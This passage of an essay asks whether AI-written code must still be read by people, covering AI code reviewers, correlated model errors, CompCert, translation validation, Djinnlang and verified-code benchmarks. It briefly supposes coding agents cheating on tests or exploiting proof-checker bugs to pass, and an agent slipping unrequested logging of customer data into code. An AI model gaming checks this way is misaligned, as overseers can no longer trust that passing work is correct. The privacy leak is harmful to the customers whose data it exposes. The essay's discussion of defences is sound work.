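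The reviewer, who had written that function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The crash was gone, but Vendetect now produced no output and its unit tests failed. Running the program and its tests exposed the fault, which the reviewer had missed when reading the explanation.

The reviewer knew that the function never called itself more than a few times, so deep recursion was an unlikely cause of the crash. The reviewer went back to the original code, reproduced the crash, and found the real cause after some minutes of debugging. The developer's repository contained two files whose names differed only in a capital letter, which macOS by default treats as the same name. Git, the program that manages the repository, reported an error, and Vendetect displayed it in a way that made it look like a bug in Vendetect.

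A rule that automatically blocks changes that fail their tests would have stopped this one without anyone reading the code, though it would not have explained the crash. Without the tests, the developer might easily have missed the fault and concluded that nobody had copied anything, because an empty result is a valid output from a plagiarism detector.

### AI models as reviewers

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that an AI model reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well such reviewers work. They gave three Claude models 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but stricter checks showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the code, run it and write their own tests. These are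 the results at the highest of three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers:

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 |

The reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong changes, but these were difficult cases that had already passed one set of tests. The labels are also debatable. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have called for the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so the reviewer may have been right to accept the change. No people reviewed the same 90 changes, so the results don't show whether a human reviewer would have done better.

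Even an unreliable reviewer can be worth paying for. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django changes that pass the benchmark is wrong. At that rate, a review by Opus, which costs about 12 cents, cuts the share of wrong changes among those accepted from 16.7% to 8.8%. Asking Opus again is less useful. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes twice and never changed its verdict, although by the rule of three it could still do so in up to 15% of cases.

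AI reviewers seem to be best at finding faults that are visible in the code itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. Claude found every textbook mistake, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When a bug instead broke a convention that the code didn't state, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much the code revealed about the convention. No reviewer, human or AI, could tell from `total > 50` alone that a shop meant to include orders of exactly 50.

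An AI review can also serve as advice for a human reader. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems. The reviews did not increase the number of serious problems they found, save them time or make them more confident.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first one misses. Suppose that out of 1,000 faults, one reviewer misses 100 and another misses 50, or 5%. If their errors are unrelated, the second also misses 5% of the first reviewer's 100, so 5 faults get past both. But if the first reviewer misses all the faults that the second does, 50 get past both, as many as if the second had reviewed the code alone.

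Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that also covers the cases in between. If the reviewers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the faults, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For the two reviewers above, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
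|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 5 |
| 0.26 | 22 |
| 0.36 | 29 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

The two middle values come from experiments in which pairs of open-weight models judged whether statements were true. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both figures are based on what the researchers could read from the models' internal activity, not on the models' written answers.

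Choosing a reviewer from another family would therefore help somewhat in this example, but it made almost no difference in the experiments. In pairs from different families, both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the models' activity, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. A model's accuracy mattered more than its family because accuracy varied so much between models. Judging statements is simpler than reviewing code, so the exact figures may not carry over.

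Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong.

Human programmers share mistakes too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the idea of having several people write the same program separately and letting the programs vote on each answer. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar readings to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

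The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number at 127 if the failures had been unrelated. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

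*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Forty-eight programs, written by five agent systems in three programming languages, passed the first 200 tests. More than half then made no mistakes in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been unrelated.

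Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. Agents from several companies made this mistake in all three languages.

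Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Voting works well when only one program makes a mistake, but it fails when two of the three are wrong together. The worst trio failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit across 224 programming problems. Trios got 43% of the improvement they would have had if their programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written all three.

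Shape of Code suggests that AI-written code may not need to become as reliable as compiled code if vendors ensure that their models' mistakes are not correlated. The evidence here suggests that they still are. Compilers do better, since Csmith's developers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Diverse double-compiling can tolerate ordinary shared mistakes because it looks for a planted backdoor, but code reviewers are supposed to find ordinary mistakes.

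### Who answers for unread code

Seemann imagines a company that releases unread code with fewer defects than any comparable human team's. Some defects will still reach users, and a few may break the law or injure somebody. He then imagines a trial in which a developer blames the AI model, and the judge points out that the developer signed off on the release: "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." He compares this with Denmark's approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system in June 2026, which left responsibility with the driver.

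Liability doesn't by itself require anyone to read the code. A company that releases a miscompiled program also has to deal with the consequences, but few people would call it careless for not reading the machine code. It can point to the compiler's long public record. A company that releases unread AI-written code has to rely mainly on its own tests and other checks, so it needs to keep evidence that they were good enough.

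Nominal review is worse, because anyone who approves a change without reading it accepts responsibility for it without reducing the risk. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all changes received a human approval with no comment, though some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to correct.

### What else reading is for

Review does more than find defects. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which 15% of the changes developers made after review affected how the program worked, and the rest concerned matters such as structure and documentation. The comparison with compilers is strongest for defects, because a long public record shows how rarely compilers introduce them.

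Readers can also notice behaviour that nobody requested. Suppose a company asks an agent to let customers download their invoices as PDF files, and the agent writes this:

```python
def download_invoice(invoice):
    log.info("creating PDF: " + invoice.text)
    return make_pdf(invoice)
```

The PDF is correct, so a test of the PDF passes. But the function also copies each customer's name, address and purchases into a log file that many employees may be able to read. Few people would think to test for this, but someone reading the code might notice it in seconds. Semantic preservation stops a correct compiler from adding such a line. The request didn't mention logging, so nothing in it stopped the agent from adding one.

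Reading the code also keeps people able to maintain the system. *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* argues that this should become the main purpose of review within a team. ezyang, who wrote it and works on the machine-learning library PyTorch, gives the example of AI-written code that keeps checking for situations the rest of the system already rules out. An AI model could remove the checks if somebody asked. The review matters because the colleague who submitted the code either hadn't read it or had a different idea of how the system works, and the reviewer and the colleague need to settle that before they build on it. Martin's agents could pass all his tests without anyone having that conversation. The Kate test comes closer to this purpose, because it depends on whether an experienced engineer would want to change the code.

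Programmers who stopped reading machine code kept this understanding because they still read the source, and they changed a program by editing its source and recompiling. A team that stops reading AI-written source can read only its prompts and specifications, which leave much of the program's behaviour open.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Some research cited by He and colleagues found that AI-written code weakened developers' understanding of their systems, but a controlled experiment they also cite found that developers had no more trouble extending code that other people had written with AI help than code written without it. Those developers could read the code they were extending. Where agents also do the maintenance, a team may manage for a long time without reading the code, until the agents misdiagnose a failure.

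## Proof in place of reading

Reviewers miss faults, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee by proving that a program meets a formal specification on every input, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Some compiler developers have proved a whole compiler correct. Others leave the compiler unverified and check each program it produces. This second approach also works for programs generated by an AI model.

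### CompCert's theorem

Csmith never found a bug in the optimiser of CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, sets out what such a proof must establish. Let $S$ be a source program and $C$ the compiled program. An observable behaviour $B$ records a program's input and output and whether it finishes, and $S \Downarrow B$ means that $S$ can behave in that way. $\text{Safe}(S)$ means that $S$ never performs an undefined operation. The theorem is then

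$$\text{Comp}(S) = \text{OK}(C) \;\wedge\; \text{Safe}(S) \;\Longrightarrow\; \forall B,\; \big(C \Downarrow B \Rightarrow S \Downarrow B\big).$$

CompCert's correctness theorem guarantees that if the compiler accepts a program that never does anything undefined, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source permits. CompCert may refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless.

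CompCert translates a program in several passes. For each pass, the proof defines which states of the program's earlier version match which states of its later version. It shows that whenever the earlier version takes a step from a matching state, the later version can take steps with the same visible effects and reach a matching state again. When the earlier version reaches an undefined operation, it has no next step, so there is no step to match, and the proof places no limits on what the compiled program does from there.

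*Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) gives an example in which the theorem holds even when the compiled program jumps into a function that the source never calls. The test program writes a chosen number of copies of that function's address into an array with ten places. With 9 copies, the program that CompCert produces prints "normal". With 12, it writes past the array and over the address where execution should continue, jumps into the function, and prints "quack".

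CompCert does promise more than the C standard, though. *Module Complements*, part of CompCert's proof, shows that the compiled program still performs the visible actions that come before an undefined step. If a program prints a message and then divides by zero, the standard lets a compiler drop the message, but CompCert has to keep it.

By 2009 the project had taken four years and produced a compiler with only basic optimisations. CompCert still lacks many of the optimisations in gcc and LLVM, partly because they are hard to prove correct. AI may change that. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean, a system for writing and checking proofs, in six weeks. A port is easier than an original proof because somebody has already worked out what to prove and how.

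### Checking one translation at a time

Translation validation relies on a separate tool, called a validator, instead of a proof about the compiler. Kim and colleagues used it to check AI-written Rust.

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks LLVM's optimisations by proof. The tool translates the versions of a function before and after an optimisation into formulas, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one did not allow. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the optimisation was correct for that function.

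One of the bugs that Alive2 found involved adding four 8-bit numbers, each between −128 and 127:

```c
r = a + b + c + d;         // before: one addition after another
r = (a + c) + (b + d);     // after: the first two additions run together
```

For the numbers 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running totals are 100, 0, 100 and 0, which all fit. The new version adds 100 to 100 and gets 200, which doesn't fit. On ordinary hardware the numbers would wrap round and the final answer would still be 0. But LLVM had kept a marker that allows later optimisations to assume no overflow, so the new version had undefined behaviour that the original didn't. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by dropping the marker.

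Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs. LLVM was passing these tests because they mostly compared its output with text a developer had written down as correct. Some bugs arose because LLVM's documentation was vague about how one instruction should treat undefined values, and different parts of the compiler relied on different interpretations. The team had to help LLVM's developers agree on a specification before anyone could say which part was wrong.

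Alive2 checks each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a fault that appears later. It missed 7 of 36 known bugs. During compilation of the SQLite database, optimisations changed about 12,200 function versions. Alive2 proved 2,314 of these changes correct and flagged 38 as wrong. Most of the rest used features it did not support or took too long to check.

### From the seL4 kernel to its binary

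Validation can cover an entire program if the program is small enough. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with about 9,500 lines of C, and its developers had already proved that this source code meets a specification. But users run the binary, and gcc had no proof. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, extended the proof to the machine code in four steps:

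1. They translated the C source into a simple language of assignments, branches and function calls.
2. They translated the 11,736 machine instructions into the same language, using a detailed formal model of the ARM processor.
3. For each function, they asked a solver for an input on which the two versions gave different results.
4. Where the solver proved that there was none, they had shown that gcc compiled that function correctly.

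The C version also includes checks for overflow, bad pointers and other undefined operations. The validator can assume that these checks never fail, because the earlier proof about the source established that they don't. The seL4 developers had therefore already proved the condition $\text{Safe}(S)$, which most CompCert users have to take on trust.

The method covered every function in the earlier proof at optimisation level `-O1`. At the usual `-O2`, it worked for most functions without loops. Compiling at `-O1` instead made the kernel's operations 15–20% slower. The method did not cover the assembly routines or the code that controls hardware directly.

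The seL4 team could have used CompCert, but the two projects' proofs used different logical systems and slightly different formal accounts of C. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, adds that gcc produced faster code. With validation, it doesn't matter whether gcc follows the C standard, so long as the binary does what the proof about the source assumes. Validation requires upkeep because each new binary needs a new check. In 2025 Spinale was rebuilding the tool to handle later changes to seL4 and gcc.

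### Why checking suits an unreliable generator

Leroy proves that an untrusted compiler becomes as trustworthy as a verified one if a verified validator checks everything it produces. The combined compiler is

$$\text{Comp}'(S) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \text{Comp}(S) = \text{OK}(C) \text{ and } \text{Validate}(S, C) = \text{true} \\ \text{Error} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The argument doesn't depend on how $\text{Comp}$ works, so $\text{Comp}$ could be gcc, a random number generator or an AI model. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model always writes correct code, but checking one program it has written is an ordinary verification problem. The compiler can also supply a proof with its output, so the validator only has to check that proof.

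With a sound proof checker, an unreliable model takes longer to produce a program but doesn't introduce faults. Suppose a model writes a correct program with a valid proof half the time. The checker accepts only correct programs, so the model needs two attempts on average. If an AI reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on the Django changes checked the same model's programs instead, about a third of the programs it accepted would be wrong.

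An existing program can serve as the specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that rewrite a function to make it faster and prove in Lean that the new version is equivalent to the old one. The agents produced verified improvements for 156 of 189 functions in the VERINA benchmark. This is translation validation with an AI model as the optimiser. New software has no old version to compare against, so somebody has to write the specification.

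### Djinnlang

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, present a programming language in which people write nothing else. A program is a list of constraints on each function's output, and an AI model writes the code. The model also has to prove that its code is correct in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks programs against stated conditions. Here is a Djinnlang function that finds the highest price in a list:

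```
func max(prices: seq<int>) -> m: int
requires |prices| >= 1:      # the list is not empty
    m in prices              # the answer is one of the prices
    for p in prices:
        p <= m               # no price is higher
```

This looks like a program, but none of it runs. The lines state facts that must all be true at once, and their order doesn't matter. The process works like this:

1. A translator, which is a conventional program, turns the constraints into a Dafny specification and a set of proof obligations, with blanks for the code and the proofs.
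2. A coding agent fills in the blanks.
3. A checking program translates the constraints again, in case the agent has altered the specification. It confirms that every obligation still has its original wording and rejects shortcuts such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof.
4. Dafny checks the code and proofs. If it rejects them, the agent reads the error messages and tries again.
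5. When everything passes, Dafny compiles the code.

A proof that code meets its specification would not be enough to stop the model from making choices that belong to the programmer, because a loose specification permits many programs. Djinnlang therefore has two further obligations. Write $pre(x)$ for the conditions on the input $x$, and $q(x, o)$ for the statement that output $o$ satisfies the constraints. Some output must exist,

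$$\forall x.\; pre(x) \Rightarrow \exists o.\; q(x, o),$$

and no two different outputs may satisfy the constraints,

$$\forall x, o_1, o_2.\; pre(x) \wedge q(x, o_1) \wedge q(x, o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2.$$

For `max`, an output exists because every non-empty list has a highest price. If the list has one price, that price is the highest. Each further price either exceeds the highest so far and replaces it, or leaves it unchanged. To show that there is only one output, suppose $o_1$ and $o_2$ both satisfy the constraints. $o_1$ is in the list and no price in the list is higher than $o_2$, so $o_1 \le o_2$. By the same argument with $o_1$ and $o_2$ swapped, $o_2 \le o_1$, so they are equal.

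One of these proofs fails if any line of the specification is left out. For the prices 5, 3 and 7, the full specification permits only 7. Without the line `m in prices`, it would also permit 8 or 100. Without the last constraint, it would also permit 5 and 3. If the list could be empty, an empty list would have no valid output.

Together the two obligations require $S(x)$, the set of permitted outputs, to have exactly one member for every valid input. A prompt such as "add error handling to this function" fails that requirement. In Djinnlang, the programmer would have to choose one way of handling errors before the code could compile. Henniger and colleagues conclude that people almost never need to read the generated code and an agent can rewrite it from the specification at any time.

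### What Djinnlang costs

Henniger and colleagues gave three specifications to two agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both proved all 256 obligations. The table shows what it took to get the first verified version of each program, with costs calculated at the models' list prices.

| Program | Specification | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 lines | $51, 1.8 hours | $4.31, 13 minutes |
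| File compressor | 81 lines | $236, 6.3 hours | $8.87, 23 minutes |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 lines | $73, 1.3 hours | $3.02, 13 minutes |

A conventional compiler would handle programs of this size in seconds for almost nothing. But Djinnlang's prices are low compared with the cost of paying people to write the proofs, and the team suggests it for software that will be used for a long time.

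The programs also differed greatly in speed, which the specifications did not mention. After each agent spent one round making its programs faster, Claude's Sudoku solver finished a set of hard puzzles in 0.13 seconds, while GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. Programs produced by different conventional compilers also vary in speed, but rarely by a factor of more than 300.

The team had chosen programs with fairly compact specifications, but it also ran a larger test on Djinnlang's own translator. The translator's specification was 4,088 lines long, and from it GPT-6 Astra produced 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof. The work took several days and would have cost about $1,950 at list prices. The test shows that the method can handle a program of some size, but reading the specification would save little effort over reading the code. Henniger and colleagues had deliberately repeated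 themselves in the specification, so it could have been shorter.

### Benchmarks for verified code

The Djinnlang results would have been surprising a year earlier. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of it written out.

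By June 2026, Breen, Letson and colleagues had verified 92.7% of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, as described in *AxDafny*. Each program in this benchmark comes with its specification, so only the proof is missing. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported in October that agents had proved every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. In November, *Eureka* (2026) reported success rates of 99.5% on the 189 tasks in VERINA and 100% on the 77 in AlgoVeri.

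Much of the improvement comes from giving a model the checker's feedback. According to *Eureka*, general-purpose models proved at most 19.6% of VERINA tasks, even with 128 attempts at each, while agents that revised their work using Lean's feedback all proved at least 84.7%.

Larger programs are still difficult to verify. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave eight agents 159 existing Rust programs with human-written specifications and asked them to prove in Lean that each program met its specification. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% within 100 tool calls. It proved 89.2% of the smaller programs, which averaged 87 lines, and 50.0% of the larger ones, which averaged 289. GPT-6 Sol came second with 18.9%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 proved only 3.8%, so the ability is new and improving fast.

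Loops and recursion took much of the effort. To prove a loop correct, an agent has to find an invariant, a fact that stays true after every pass. In a loop that stores the highest price in `m`, the invariant is that `m` is the highest price seen so far. Invariants for a graph algorithm can be much harder to find.

These benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent can prove a given statement. Customers' software usually comes without a statement to prove, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how well its results carry over to code whose specification someone still has to write.

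### What still has to be read

AI-written mathematics raises the same issue. An AI model might write a proof of VP ≠ VNP that Lean then checks. The theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the permanent is $ad + bc$.

Lean has checked every step of such a proof, so we can know that the formal statement is true without reading the proof, but somebody still needs to read the statement and its definitions. Suppose the definition of a calculation had accidentally allowed additions and left out multiplications. The theorem would then be easy to prove, since no amount of adding the entries gives $ad + bc$ for every matrix. Lean would accept a short proof, but the theorem proved would be different from the intended one and much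 less interesting.

Software can check part of this. Li and Wang used a tool called Lean Comparator, which rejects a proof if the agent has changed the statement or added assumptions. The tool cannot check whether the original statement matches what people meant.

"Verified" can mean very little when the statement being proved is weak or missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of simple exercises, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no general claim about their results. For those programs, Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The earlier method did not call for such claims, and the mistake is reporting the acceptance rate as if it measured correctness.

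Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, in which every program has to refer to a stated specification. On two sets of Rust problems, between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They illustrate one possible reason with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

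Djinnlang would reject that specification, because 0 and 1 both satisfy it. But it would not reject a specification that is precise and wrong. If a shop wants orders of exactly 50 to qualify for free delivery, the constraint `total > 50` gives a single answer for every order, but that answer is wrong when the total is 50.

Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same intention in several ways. If the programmer adds that an order of 50 qualifies, the constraints contradict each other for that order. No valid output exists, so the proof fails and the programmer learns of the mistake before the program runs. Failed proofs exposed four real mistakes in the translator's specification while Henniger and colleagues were drafting it. Repetition helps less if the programmer has misunderstood the shop's rule, because both lines will contain the same mistake. Tests with answers from the shop's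 manager can still catch it, and so can a manager who reads the specification.

### Properties outside the specification

A proof covers only what is in its specification. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor satisfied every proof obligation, then crashed on the speed tests because it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to track function calls. Dafny's rules assume that there is always enough stack.

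A proof can also use different kinds of numbers from the program. *AutoSpec* replaces floating-point numbers with exact ones, and many fixed-size integers with unlimited ones, to make its programs easier to reason about. A proof using these replacements would not catch an overflow or the rounding error that turns a count of 10 into 9. Li and Wang say that they are proving the idealised calculation correct, not the exact behaviour of the Rust program.

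Djinnlang also does not cover timing leaks, and Henniger and colleagues expect that languages of this kind will remain unable to handle the most sensitive cryptographic code. They do plan to let programmers limit how fast a program's running time may grow with its input.

The usual reply is that people can add a missing property once they know it matters. The proofs about seL4 cover correct results and also security, including limits on how information may flow between programs. The binary check extends these proofs to the machine code. Monniaux added to CompCert a defence against overwritten return addresses and proved that it doesn't change what correct programs do. With this defence, the test program stops with an error instead of printing "quack".

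A language can also rule out some unwanted behaviour. A Djinnlang `func` may not have side effects, so an agent could not add a line that copies a customer's invoice to a log file. This is an advantage over testing, because the programmer doesn't have to think of log files first. But the language rules out only the kinds of behaviour its designers thought of.

### Faults in the checker

Proof checkers are programs and have bugs. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) cites an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, which checks CompCert's proof. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3, the solver that Alive2 and Dafny rely on, give wrong answers.

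Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that such a bug has let a false claim into CompCert's proof. They assume that CompCert's developers would not exploit a bug on purpose, so somebody would have had to trigger it by accident, in a way that looked innocent to readers and produced a faulty optimisation rare enough to escape testing.

That assumption is weaker for a coding agent. An agent that revises a proof until the checker accepts it may end up with a valid proof or one that exploits a bug in the checker, and it gets the same message either way. Agents sometimes cheat on tests, so a team should expect a few to try exploiting checker bugs too.

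There are good defences against bugs in a proof checker. Coq lets complicated tools search for a proof, but a smaller program, the kernel, checks it, so only bugs in the kernel and a few other parts matter. A team can also run a second checker, so that an agent would have to get a false proof past both. It can keep the proofs and check them again whenever someone fixes a bug in the checker, whereas a human reviewer's approval can't be rerun if the reviewer turns out to have missed something because they were tired.

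Compilation can still introduce a fault into a proved program. Djinnlang's programs pass through Dafny's compiler and then Microsoft's .NET tools, and neither has been proved correct. Checking the binary, as seL4's developers did, would rule out such faults but would require another set of proofs.

### Software that resists a formal statement

A helpful answer, a pleasant screen design or a good film recommendation has no exact definition, unlike a highest price. For much the same reason, StrongDM had an AI model judge whether its software satisfied users. Even ordinary business software may have no complete specification to formalise. Henniger and colleagues cite Mike Dodds of the research company Galois, who argues that most systems have only partial and contradictory specifications. They also cite an argument that writing specifications is mainly a problem of how people work with computers,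 and that better models will not solve it.

Djinnlang also can't describe programs in which several threads share memory, because the order in which the threads run may affect the result, and Henniger and colleagues don't yet know how to reconcile that with a rule that permits only one output.

The best reply is to prove only part of the system. A bank's programmer can formally specify that no customer may transfer more than their balance, even though nobody can formally define a good answer from the bank's chatbot. If every payment has to pass through a small verified component that enforces this rule, a badly written chatbot can't overdraw customers' accounts, though it may still give them bad answers. seL4's design follows the same principle. The kernel is small enough to verify and isolates the programs running on it from one another. Nearly all device drivers run outside the kernel,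 where a fault can do less damage.
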